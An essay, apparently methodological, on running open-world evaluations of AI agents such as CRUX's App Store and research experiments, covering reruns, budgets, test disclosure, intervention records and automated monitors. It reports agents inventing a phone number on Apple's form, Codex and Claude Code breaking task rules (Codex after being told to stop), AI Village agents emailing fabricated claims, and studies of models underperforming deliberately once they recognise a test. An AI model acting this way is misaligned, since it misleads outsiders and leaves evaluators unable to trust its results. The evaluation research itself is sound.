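An evaluator can deal with both changed websites and questions of unequal difficulty by running the old model again alongside the new one. Here is an invented example. In the first year, a programme gives a task to the best model available, and people have to intervene 5 times. In the second year, a new model does the task with 1 intervention. It looks as if the new model has saved four interventions. But the programme also reruns the old model in the second year, with the same scaffold as before, and this time it needs only 3. The saving then splits into two parts:

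5 − 1 = (5 − 3) + (3 − 1).

The old model hasn't changed, so the first two saved interventions come from changes in the environment. Perhaps the website has a clearer form, or someone has posted a guide. Only the other two come from the new model. This split assumes the new model would also have needed two more interventions under the first year's conditions. Nobody can check this because last year's internet is no longer available.

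Rerunning the older model also doesn't show how much the new model learned in training. The agents in Epoch AI's test were offline, so their environment hadn't changed, and rerunning Fable 5 would probably have given about the same result as before. An evaluator would then have credited Astra's whole improvement to greater research ability, although Owen and Bye think most of it came from memory. Evaluators therefore also need to search the logs for signs that the new model already knew the answer.

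Another limit is noise. Suppose that interventions happen independently of one another, so that the number per run follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. If the old model's true averages are 5 in the first year and 3 in the second, the difference between one run from each year has a standard deviation of

√(5 + 3) ≈ 2.8.

This is more than the difference of 2 that the evaluator is trying to detect, so a single pair of runs can't show that the environment became easier. With eight runs in each year, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1, and a difference of 2 begins to be distinguishable from chance. Eight runs for each of the three combinations of model and year makes 24 runs. At the App Store experiment's price of about $1,000 a run, they would cost about $24,000, not including the cost of reading the logs.

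Old models also become unavailable, as AI Digest has found with the agents in AI Village. A programme can partly work around this by running each outgoing model alongside its successor while both are available. Comparing model A with B one year and B with C the next gives an indirect comparison of A with C. The uncertainty grows with every link, so after several years only large changes will be detectable.

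For most programmes, one rerun of an old model is still worth the money. It can reveal a large effect of the environment, though it won't measure that effect precisely. If an old model that failed completely last year now finishes the task without help, the task has become much easier, and the new model's success is weak evidence of progress.

### Breadth or depth

CRUX initially planned to cover a wide range of domains. Its April list of future topics included AI research, AI governance, video generation, physical tasks and harder software engineering. This breadth makes sense for a programme that aims to warn institutions early, because nobody knows where the next important ability will appear. But each new domain needs different experts and tools, and the team has to learn its pitfalls from the beginning.

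Depth is useful because one task seldom represents a whole domain. OpenAI's breakdown gives success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, though both are part of AI research and development at a single company. An evaluator who tested only monitoring would think agents were much closer to mastering the field than one who tested only inference code.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that their two papers may not represent AI research in general, especially incremental work that needs less creativity. They also don't know how much progress at the leading developers depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. Testing more papers would help with the first uncertainty but not the second, which is about how AI companies work.

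They plan to follow up with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds, and according to the essay on the experiment, shadow evaluations will continue regularly. This is a partial move away from the April plan of constant new tasks, and probably a wise one. A small team can return to one domain often enough to learn its pitfalls and see some change over time, and use occasional single tests to look for surprises elsewhere. A programme that ran only single tests would have to learn a domain from scratch each time, without the benefit of returning to it.

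### What makes a good task

A task's result should matter to someone who can act on it. Apple, for example, could use CRUX's early warning about automated submissions. It is less clear who would act on learning that agents had written a browser few people would use.

A good task also covers something that existing tests miss. Benchmarks already tested coding thoroughly, but not the steps Kapoor and colleagues wanted to examine, such as signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and reviewers whom the agent didn't control. Evaluators also have to be able to remove incidental obstacles without doing the tested work themselves. Separating the two was fairly easy in this case because Apple's rules already reserved some steps for people.

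Uncertainty about the outcome is another reason to choose a task, because an experiment teaches informed people little for its cost if they are all sure of the result beforehand and turn out to be right. The twelve collaborators who predicted the research experiment's results gave median estimates of a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that they would produce lesser findings of interest to the original authors. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop they couldn't escape, which didn't happen.

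Finally, the task should allow for partial success. A strict standard such as "as good as an employee" is easy to understand, but agents may fail it for years while improving a great deal. If the reviewers in the research experiment had only accepted or rejected the papers, it would have recorded little more than two rejections. Because they wrote full reviews, CRUX could report that the reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature review and recognised their own early ideas in the agents' hypotheses.

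### The C compiler and the Cursor browser

Evaluators need to say what they are measuring, and what will count as success, before the run starts. Two projects from early 2026 drew sharply different opinions because the people behind them hadn't done this clearly. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Claude's program could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed a large fraction of the standard test suites. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, coordinated the agents that wrote a web browser called FastRender. It had more than a million lines of code and could display simple websites.

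Users complained on the projects' public pages that the compiler needed extra setup to compile "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes. The browser could hang on its welcome page when built with the standard script. Critics took such faults as evidence that the projects had failed, while admirers pointed out that agents had worked productively for days or weeks on very large pieces of software.

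Kapoor and colleagues argue that both sides had a point, because they were judging different constructs. The projects were impressive as tests of whether agents can work for a long time on a well-defined task, but much less so as tests of whether agents can make usable software. Much of the criticism was about qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance, which are hard to specify and which agents' developers may sacrifice to finish sooner. A sentence at the start of each write-up saying what it tested could have prevented much of the argument. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame Carlini or Lin, who were among the first to try such experiments and couldn't have known how people would react.

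The App Store experiment could easily have caused the same dispute. The finished app has a sound switch that doesn't work, and one of the screenshots on its store page has obvious formatting errors. But CRUX had defined success as getting the app published, so these faults belong in the write-up but don't overturn the finding.

A headline number isn't enough to make a claim clear. In February 2026, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rewrite Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, and announced that the new version covered 94% of the original and cost $1,100. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and pointed out how much the result depended on tests and software that people had already built. The coverage figure may well have been accurate, but it didn't measure security or reliance on existing work.

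A compiler project from October 2026 had a clearer target. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026), the developer Theo Browne published a version of the compiler for the TypeScript programming language that Claude Opus 5.5 had translated into Rust. It passed all 181,711 test cases carried over from the original and ran 1.61 times as fast on real projects. Test results and speed are much better measures of whether software works for its users than the size of the code. They don't show that anyone could maintain the code, which Browne has said he never read.

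The two compilers were built under conditions too different to show a trend. Carlini's agents wrote theirs from scratch, while Browne's had an existing compiler to copy and a full set of tests to aim at. AI Central makes a closer comparison between Browne's version, which cost about $24,000, and an earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex, which cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84% compatibility. It treats the difference as a measure of a year's progress in AI. Progress may explain some of the difference, but Claude succeeded after abandoning the failed code and starting again. Someone would have to give the older model the same clean start to find out how much of the saving came from the change of model.

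### Refreshed benchmarks as an alternative

Benchmark designers deal with contamination and rising ability by regularly replacing questions. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index of AI models three times within about a week, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy to separate the best models, and added harder tests. It also raised the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45% to make memorised answers less useful.

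The revisions erased Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 led by 66 points to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 four days later. After another three days, the two models were tied at 53. This could happen without either model changing, because the tests had changed. Fable 5.1 did better on knowledge and scientific computing, while Astra did better on command-line work and automation, so the ranking depended on how much of each the index contained.

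Artificial Analysis could at least score older models on the new version. Its revised table also included Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could still compare old and new models under the same conditions. Open-world evaluations can do the same by rerunning the old model, but this is far easier when a computer does the grading. However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes or judge whether they test anything useful, whereas anyone can read CRUX's App Store logs.

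Realistic benchmarks are also expensive to replace. OpenAI's GDPval needed hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after the benchmark came out, while AI's effects on the economy remained small. Several other well-known benchmarks have needed successors within two years, and some of those successors are already close to their limits. Reusing the shared tasks and code that Ghosh recommends should make frequent updates cheaper.

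A refreshed benchmark is better for ranking models, but it is less suited to testing whether an agent can get something approved by a real institution. For example, no benchmark includes Apple's reviewers, and a designer who simulated them would have to guess what they would approve.

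## Preparing and rehearsing a run

Before an open-world evaluation starts, the evaluators have to define success, choose a model and a scaffold, give the agent a computer and accounts, and set a budget. Then they usually hold a dry run to expose faults in the setup before the real run. For the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight person-hours and $50 in API calls on the setup and held two dry runs.

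### The question and the success criterion

The evaluation tested whether an agent could get an app through Apple's submission process. The process requires certificates, provisioning profiles (files that control where an app may run), a privacy policy, questionnaires, screenshots and a store description. If Apple's reviewers reject the app, the developer has to work out what went wrong, fix it and resubmit.

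The main success criterion was publication, which was Apple's decision, so the team couldn't grade its own agent generously. But the criterion is crude, since Apple approved the app despite its faulty sound switch and screenshot.

As a secondary measure, the team counted interventions, separating those that were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure from those caused by the agent's mistakes.

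### The model and the scaffold

Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that works with models from several developers, and let the model decide how much to reason at each step. OpenClaw was popular and easy to configure, could operate a browser, and supported tasks lasting days. The team kept most of its default settings so that the result would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. They wrote a prompt, gave the agent deeper access to its computer, and added a subagent, a helper that works under the main agent. The subagent checked the main agent's work and woke it every five minutes to look for news from Apple. Adding it seemed a minor change but made the run much more expensive.

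Keeping the defaults is in some tension with CRUX's aim of measuring best-case performance, since a scaffold tuned to the task might do better. This matters little here because the agent succeeded. If it had failed, it would have been unclear whether a better scaffold would have changed the result. This problem arose in CRUX's research experiment, where the agents did fail. Two-thirds of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had said that scaffold limitations might explain a failed run.

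The research experiment also used OpenClaw, so that the team could switch between developers' models. However, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the scaffold effectively in an early trial, and the team switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Partway through the main runs, the team found that OpenClaw mishandled the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, and that this crashed the session. The team patched the scaffold to restart the session and point the agent back to its project files. These restarts happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

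Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts affected the outcome, since the two runs failed in much the same way despite having different numbers of restarts. Comparing two runs on different questions can't rule out an effect. There is better evidence for their view in the reviews. The reviewers mainly criticised the agents' choice of data and experiments, which a few lost sessions don't obviously explain.

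The team now expects each developer's scaffold to be more reliable with that developer's models. But a programme that uses these scaffolds gives up a common one, so any comparison between a Claude model and a GPT model also compares their scaffolds.

CRUX also tried having a model improve the scaffold. It gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from earlier trials and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and added and removed rules. None of this seemed to address the underlying problems. In mid-2026, at least, the evaluators still had to do most of this work themselves.

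### The computer, the accounts and the safeguards

In the App Store experiment, the agent worked on a macOS virtual machine, a simulated Mac that kept it away from the team's own files. The agent had administrator rights and could see the screen and control the interface. The team also gave it a Gmail account for writing to Apple, a GitHub account for storing code and hosting the privacy policy, and an Apple developer account.

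Such wide permissions are risky, especially as OpenClaw has known security weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues accepted the risk because they wanted to find the limits of what the agent could do. They noted that the same weaknesses may deter businesses from using such scaffolds. As safeguards, they relied on the virtual machine, daily checks of the agent's progress, and Apple's requirement that a person approve the release. The virtual machine could protect the team's files, but it couldn't stop the agent from sending a foolish email or entering false information in one of Apple's forms.

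The team also set up logging in advance to record every action, the agent's reasoning and its screenshots. Evaluators can't recreate this record afterwards, so a gap in the logging is one of the worst faults a dry run can miss.

The eight person-hours and $50 covered the virtual machine, the logging and the accounts. This is noticeable overhead for one evaluation, but a spammer would need to do the setup only once. Over 1,000 apps, it comes to five cents and about half a minute of work per app. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the setup would not deter spammers. That is probably right, but spammers would face other obstacles. People would still have to handle some of the log-ins, and Apple could close an account that submitted hundreds of apps, forcing the spammer to create another.

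### What the dry runs tested

In the two dry runs, the agent went through the task but stopped before submission. It wrote and built the app from the command line. It used a browser to log in to App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers, where it retrieved certificates and filled in forms. Some commands froze because macOS was waiting for someone to click a permission box. The agent took screenshots, found the box and simulated a click on "Allow". This was useful to know because earlier agents had often failed to use graphical interfaces.

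The dry runs also exposed bugs in the scaffold, which the team fixed before the main run. But repeated rehearsal can bias the result in the agent's favour, because evaluators may end up with a scaffold that works only for the task they rehearsed. In the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues guarded against this by allowing only scaffold changes that would help with machine-learning research in general. It also helps to clear the agent's memory files after each rehearsal and to report the number of rehearsals, so that readers can tell a first attempt from a practised one.

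The team ended its dry runs before submission to keep test apps out of Apple's review queue. Apple's reviewers had not agreed to take part in a rehearsal, and other developers were waiting for reviews. A practice submission might also have added another ten days to the project. As a result, the team could not learn from the dry runs what happens after an app enters the queue.

| Stage | Covered by the dry runs? | What happened in the main run |
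|---|---|---|
| Writing and building the app | Yes | The agent finished, but the sound switch doesn't work |
| Certificates and forms | Partly | The agent invented a phone number |
| Waiting for review | No | Status checks cost about $975, and the agent seems to have lost track of its credentials at this stage |
| Answering reviewers' objections | No | Apple raised none |
| Release | No | The team gave its approval |

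The team could have rehearsed some of the later stages without involving Apple. An imitation status page that read "Waiting for review" would have shown within an hour or so how expensive the checks were. An invented rejection letter would have shown how the agent responds to criticism, which the main run did not show because Apple's reviewers accepted the app without substantive objections. The experiment therefore shows that an agent could get a simple app approved, but not that it could recover from a rejection, which the team had also set out to test.

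Imitations cover only the problems that evaluators think of. A dry run can also miss a fault if its settings differ from those of the main run. The research experiment's pilots ran Opus 4.8 without reasoning, so they were unlikely to expose a bug in how OpenClaw handled reasoning.

### The main run

The agent submitted its breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and approval took another ten days. People intervened five times during the run.

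According to Kapoor and colleagues, four of the interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability. Someone had to log in to the Apple developer account. The agent also needed help with two-factor authentication, because Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks on such sensitive dialogs. Someone had to restart OpenClaw's background process after a crash, and the team had to approve the release.

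The fifth was the agent's fault. It asked for help because it couldn't find the developer account credentials, which the team had already provided. A team member gave it only a hint, suggesting that it reuse them and deal with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory briefly but didn't try to sign in. Instead, it found an App Store Connect key still in the hidden folder where it belonged and used it to resume checking the app's status.

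Kapoor and colleagues fairly describe this as a failure of memory, since the agent could still authenticate once someone had prompted it. They were also right to count the intervention against the agent, because keeping track of such details for days is much of what makes a long task hard.

The agent made another mistake when Apple's review form required a phone number. Without asking anyone, it entered one from a range reserved for fictional use, and Apple approved the app anyway. The team's daily checks missed the fake number, which was found only in a later review of the logs. Recording only the outcome and the number of interventions would not have revealed it either.

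Evaluators preparing a similar task could give the agent every fact the forms ask for. This would avoid sending false information to a real company, but the evaluators would learn less about what the agent does when a fact is missing. They could test that more safely in a dry run, by leaving out a fact and reading the completed form before anyone submits it.

### Why waiting cost more than building

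Building and submitting the app cost about $25. The other $975 or so went on checking whether Apple had reviewed it. With one check every five minutes, ten days contain

12 × 24 × 10 = 2,880 checks,

so each check cost about $0.34 on average. OpenClaw's default interval is 30 minutes, which would have meant 480 checks. At the same unit cost, they would have come to about $163. The team would have learned of the approval at most half an hour later, after a wait of ten days.

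The checks were expensive because each one used the model. OpenClaw's documentation describes a "heartbeat" that periodically gives the agent a turn in its main session. The agent therefore worked with its accumulated context each time, usually only to find that nothing had changed. With some kinds of Anthropic log-in, the default interval is an hour, which would have reduced the cost to about $81 on the same assumption.

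However, the cost per check fell partway through the wait. Without being told to save money, the agent began handing the checks to subagents that didn't need the whole context and keeping shorter daily memory files. Kapoor and colleagues report that the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At 12 checks an hour, that is a drop from about $2.92 to $0.25 per check.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the change happened. Suppose the agent spent *t* hours at the higher rate and the rest of the 240 hours at the lower one. Then

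35*t* + 3(240 − *t*) = 975,

which gives *t* ≈ 8. On this simple model, the first eight hours cost about $280 and the remaining 232 hours about $695. If the agent had never economised, ten days of checks would have cost $8,400.

The $163 estimate for half-hourly checks assumes that the agent would still have started to economise after about eight hours. If it had instead done so after a certain number of checks, the expensive period would have lasted about 48 hours and the total would have been about $376. Either way, the longer interval would have saved most of the money.

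The team could also have avoided using the model for routine checks. In 2025, before the experiment, Apple introduced automatic notices that are sent to a developer's server when an app's review status changes. A small program could have received these notices and woken the agent only when there was something to do. This would have required a little more setup but cut the cost of waiting to almost nothing.

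With such a system in place, the team would not have seen the agent reduce its own costs, which was one of the more interesting findings in the logs. But the $1,000 total is a poor estimate of what the ability costs, because a spammer with a better setup might pay little more than the $25 for building and submitting. The $25 figure is therefore more important for an early warning to Apple.

### Setting a budget

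Kapoor and colleagues deliberately allowed a large budget, with a daily check on progress. At $35 an hour, an agent can spend $840 between checks, so a programme also needs an automatic spending limit or alert.

For the research experiment, CRUX based its computing budgets on the original researchers' estimates of what the agents would need. The budgets were large enough, but the agents used them badly. The agents running Opus 4.8 underspent their $3,000 budgets, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours of its time unused. Kirgis and colleagues report that it spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper.

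Evaluators could reserve part of the budget for each stage, or tell an agent to continue when it stops early. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, which ranks agents on training small language models, GPT-5.5 received a prompt to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Such help gives a better estimate of best-case performance, but it also does some of the agent's planning. An evaluation of whether an agent can manage a project by itself should let the agent decide how to divide its budget and when to stop.

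### Telling the agent about the test

In the App Store experiment, CRUX told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for human help would count against it. CRUX also told the agent that it could hand certain obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to a human without penalty. Kapoor and colleagues worried that without clear rules the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should, and so do worse than it could.

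They also think hiding a test from a frontier model is becoming impractical, partly because CRUX publishes its plans and results, so an agent with a browser could come across a description of the evaluation it is taking part in.

There is also good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the App Store experiment, scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its other models in the study.

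The App Store task may have been harder to recognise as a test than those tests, many of which were short questions and answers. It involved a real developer account, a real company and a ten-day wait. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show how often a model would wonder about this unprompted while working. CRUX may therefore have been too pessimistic about concealment for this task, though concealment will get harder with each run if a programme publishes everything.

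The case against telling the agent that it is being tested is that this may change its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but only 13.2% when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. Telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more, to 12.2%. In an evaluation of whether agents could send spam, either statement might make a model refuse more often and so hide what it can do.

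A model that suspects it is being tested also has to guess what the test rewards. In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control simulated robots, a model suspected an evaluation and considered that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. Across the hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Suspicion may not explain this difference, because the most obviously dangerous scenarios may also look the most like tests. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

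All these results concern safety, whereas CRUX was testing capability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed, but it includes a finding that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests. That finding supports CRUX's decision to disclose the test, at least for a harmless task such as publishing a breathing app.

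### What success and failure can prove

Kapoor and colleagues argue for telling the agent that it is being tested, mainly because success proves the ability whether or not the agent knows. This is true of the App Store experiment, where knowing about the test gave the agent no way around the work. Apple's reviewers were not part of the evaluation, and there was no answer key to find. The argument is weaker when an agent can pass the test by cheating. Li and colleagues point out that models may exploit their knowledge that a task is an evaluation, so a high score may show only that they found a shortcut.

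Even in the App Store experiment, the argument applies to publication but not to everything else the team observed. The agent knew that avoidable requests for help would count against it. Without that rule, it might have needed more than one avoidable intervention. The rule may also have encouraged it to invent a phone number instead of asking for one, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The rule could have this effect even if the agent didn't know about the test, since an assistant whose employer asked it not to interrupt unnecessarily might also make something up.

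Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may have the ability and not use it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments designed to make models underperform. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples, the model reasoned explicitly about the evaluation. Replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored its performance, so the models could do the tasks but chose wrong answers.

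CRUX's instructions gave its agents no similar reason to fail. In the research experiment, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and revised their papers many times, which doesn't look like deliberate underperformance. But disclosure could have affected them in subtler ways. Kirgis and colleagues had told them that reviewers would judge the papers by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the final review of its own paper, one agent complained about a heavily hedged 40-line passage that argued with imaginary reviewers. Human researchers write such passages too, so we can't tell from this whether disclosure made the paper worse. Kirgis and colleagues list this possible effect among the experiment's limitations.

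A programme could test the effect of disclosure by running the same task with and without it. Twenty full App Store runs of each kind would cost about $40,000, but the agent invented the phone number during the part of the task that cost only $25. Forty runs that stopped just before submission would cost about $1,000 and would not burden Apple's reviewers. Evaluators could use these runs to vary two instructions separately, one saying that the task is a test and the other that unnecessary requests for help will count against the agent. Ten runs of each of the four combinations would give twenty runs with each instruction and twenty without it. This would be enough to detect a large effect, such as an agent inventing a number in 70% of runs with an instruction and 30% without it, but not a small one.

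## Human help and supervision during a run

People can change a run's result after it starts by helping the agent or holding it back. Unlike benchmarks, open-world evaluations let people clear incidental obstacles, but the finished work may then be partly human. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful records, headline results can overstate how much an agent did by itself.

Their survey of ten earlier evaluations labels the human role as "setup-only" in five, "monitoring" in two, "collaborative" in two and "mixed" in one. These short labels can leave out a lot. AI Village is labelled "setup-only", although viewers helped its agents during the first months. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, staff also stepped in later, when agents seemed to give up or met technical problems they couldn't overcome.

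### The intervention record

A usable record has one line for each intervention, with the time, the trigger, who acted, exactly what they said or did, and the cause. The exact words matter because a hint can contain most of the solution. Interventions may also come from strangers. In AI Village, people and other AI agents occasionally email suggestions to the agents, even with the chat closed to viewers.

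Four categories cover most causes.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform rule | Apple blocks simulated clicks on two-factor dialogs | None, since any agent would need the same help |
| Infrastructure | The scaffold's background process crashes | Usually none, though ordinary users would face the crash too |
| Agent | The agent can't find credentials that it already has | Counts against the agent |
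| Change to the task | Evaluators extend the deadline | The result applies only to the changed task |

Sorting interventions into these categories takes judgement. Kapoor and colleagues classed the scaffold crash in the App Store experiment as infrastructure, which they describe as a judgement call. Their choice seems right, because the process that crashed was running the agent, so the agent couldn't restart itself. But the agent also had administrator rights on its computer, and if it had caused the crash by changing a setting or filling the disk, it would have been at fault. When the cause is in doubt, evaluators can report the count both ways. The App Store agent needed one avoidable intervention under CRUX's classification, or two if the crash counts against it.

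Agents can also fix some infrastructure failures themselves. During the research experiment, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. If someone had stepped in immediately, the crashes would have been recorded as an infrastructure failure, and nobody would have learned that the agent could fix them. Evaluators should therefore usually wait before helping, and record what the agent tried before they stepped in.

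### Guided and unguided agents

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how much help an agent had. CRUX member Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to turn a neural network into a computer. His unusually frank account of the help he gave them, *Can You Train a Computer?* (March 2026), describes one round in which the agents worked largely alone and another in which he guided them.

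The network had to be a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, and run programs written in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less, which is in principle enough to write any program. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic as ordinary code inside the network. To pass, the network needed 99% accuracy on a set of tests that included multiplication and square roots.

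In the first round, both agents tried to train a network and failed. Codex then built much of the forbidden logic into ordinary code around the network's learned parts, and this hybrid passed the tests. Claude Code took a similar shortcut. When Papailiopoulos asked whether part of its design was a real transformer, Claude Code said no and rebuilt the network. The new version passed within the rules, but its weights were set by hand rather than trained. Even this "unguided" success depended on an intervention, because the agent learned from the question where to look for a problem.

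In the second round, Papailiopoulos sent Codex about 26 messages over two sessions. Most urged it to try harder, for example by using a bigger model or training for longer. Codex kept taking shortcuts, even after explicit instructions to stop. He sent Claude Code 22 messages, some of which shaped the solution. He twice caught it breaking the rules. He also suggested splitting large numbers into bytes, which cut the number of symbols the network used from about 65,000 to 256. He considers this arguably the most important reason that the training worked. The trained network got more than 99.5% of about 800 test cases right, all from kinds of program whose full runs were not in its training data.

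The agent that failed had therefore received more messages than the one that succeeded. Papailiopoulos concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement. That is plausible, but the agents' problems also differed in difficulty. Codex's network had to handle values up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's had to handle values only up to about 128. Papailiopoulos says he would reject the comparison if he were reviewing it as a paper, and suspects that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance.

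The experiment is better evidence about Claude Code alone. It could do all the engineering once someone had suggested a good direction, but it hadn't found that direction by itself. To measure what guidance adds, an evaluator would have to give the same agent the same task with and without a fixed set of hints. The record should also separate encouragement, corrections, and ideas about how to solve the problem, since only those ideas make the helper a co-author of the solution.

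### The research experiment's three interventions

Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions in their main runs, all by the CRUX team.

| When | Trigger | What the team did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through the runs | A scaffold bug kept crashing the session | Changed the scaffold to restart the session | Infrastructure |
| Near the end of the original 120 hours | The agents reported that they had finished, though their own AI reviews still recommended rejection | Gave them 24 more hours | Change to the task |
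| After the agents had submitted papers | The writing was too hard to follow | Asked for a more accessible rewrite | Agent |

The bug fix has little bearing on autonomy. Kirgis and colleagues say that the agents did all the engineering without human help, and that this bug was the only technical barrier they couldn't overcome. Both can be true if maintaining the scaffold is not part of the research. The paper also mentions that people provided credentials and set up the code repository, which it doesn't count among the three. They may have done this before the agents started. Evaluators need to record when the run begins, or the count will depend on when each reader assumes it began.

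The extension is harder to classify. The agents had finished hours early and well under budget, so lack of time had not limited them. Their completion reports listed what they would do with more time, and the team gave them an extra day to do it because it wanted to see their best performance. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The other submitted a final draft that its own reviewer still rated a weak reject. Deciding whether to continue is part of managing a research project, and here people made that decision for the agents. The six days in the paper's headline include the original five and this extra day.

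Extending a run because the result is disappointing makes success more likely. If the graders had accepted either paper, CRUX would have had to report that the success came after an extension. They rejected both despite the extra day, which strengthens the negative finding.

The request for a rewrite affects the claim of autonomy most, because a researcher working alone has to notice that nobody can follow the paper, and here people noticed it for the agents. The graders probably read the rewritten versions, and they still complained about the prose. An accepted paper would have been evidence only that agents could write one after someone told them the first version was unreadable, not that they could write one alone.

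### Permission and advice

A single total of interventions does not distinguish letting an agent do something from telling it what to do. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) counted the two separately. In five runs, an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose its own research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. The logs contain no permission requests or research advice, but they do contain 19 other messages. Twelve told the agent to resume after it had reached a usage limit, two told it to resume after other stops, and five relayed a review. A second AI agent sent all 19, so a count of human actions alone would have missed them.

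The zero for advice covers only advice from people and the managing agent. The research agent also received plenty of advice from other models. A separate critic model raised between 21 and 26 points in each run, and in every run it changed how the study made its comparisons or measurements. A reviewer model made 40 criticisms of the five first drafts, and the research agent adopted all of them at least in part. Because these models are part of the system, Fujimura can fairly say that the system worked without human advice.

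People had also given guidance before the runs began. Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs, and the topics shifted markedly when the sentences about the research area changed. The final instructions were about 7,300 words long. Evaluators can always lower the number of interventions by moving help into the prompt or the scaffold. CRUX did something similar when it repeated one of its research runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped early, the software sent it back to work with a new review from another copy of the model. Readers therefore need to see the instructions and the scaffold as well as the intervention record.

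Even a neutral message can affect an agent. In three of Fujimura's runs, the research agent mistook an old resumption message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The error was too small to matter, but it led Fujimura to take all the timings from the managing agent's records. Evaluators should likewise keep the intervention record themselves rather than rely on the agent's account.

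### Protecting people outside the test

Evaluators also have to protect people who never agreed to take part. Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude models in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, according to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of the emails contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. Tekofsky reports that only dozens got through, because the agents had sent the rest to nonexistent addresses. That was luck, since the staff discovered the emails only afterwards, when they could read them in the logs but could no longer stop them from being delivered.

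A later case shows that reading an agent's log during a run can give people time to intervene. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI Village agent running Claude Opus 4.5 was preparing an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The programmer Simon Willison published extracts from its log. The agent had found Pike's address through a public record of a code change. According to one entry, it had typed the subject line but not the message and was starting another session to finish. A person or program following the log could have stopped it then. The risk extends beyond unwanted email. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached outside systems, an incident that AI Digest has compared with its own observations.

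On another occasion, when agents were recruiting people for an experiment, AI Village's staff did act in time to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. An intervention like this belongs in the record under "agent", even though it was meant to protect the participants.

### Checks, monitors and approvals

Daily checks are good for finding an agent that has silently stalled, which is why CRUX used them in the App Store experiment. But they are too slow to prevent a harmful action. Apple could have had the agent's invented phone number for most of a day before anyone looked. Daily checks would still have limited the damage in AI Village. If the agents had spread their 300 emails evenly over ten working days, a check at the end of the first day could have stopped all but the first 30.

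Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding an automated monitor, a separate agent that reviews the main agent's actions as they happen and flags anything unusual. In the essay version of their paper, they say they decided to plan such monitoring for later evaluations because of the phone number.

The main difficulty with using a monitor is false alarms. Suppose a run contains 5,000 actions, of which 5 would mislead or harm an outsider. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 4 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and the person on call may soon stop paying attention. If the monitor examines only the 100 actions that reach outsiders, including the same 5, it will still raise 4 correct alarms but only about one false one. It is better for the monitor to alert a person than to correct the agent directly, because its corrections would be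 another source of help to the agent.

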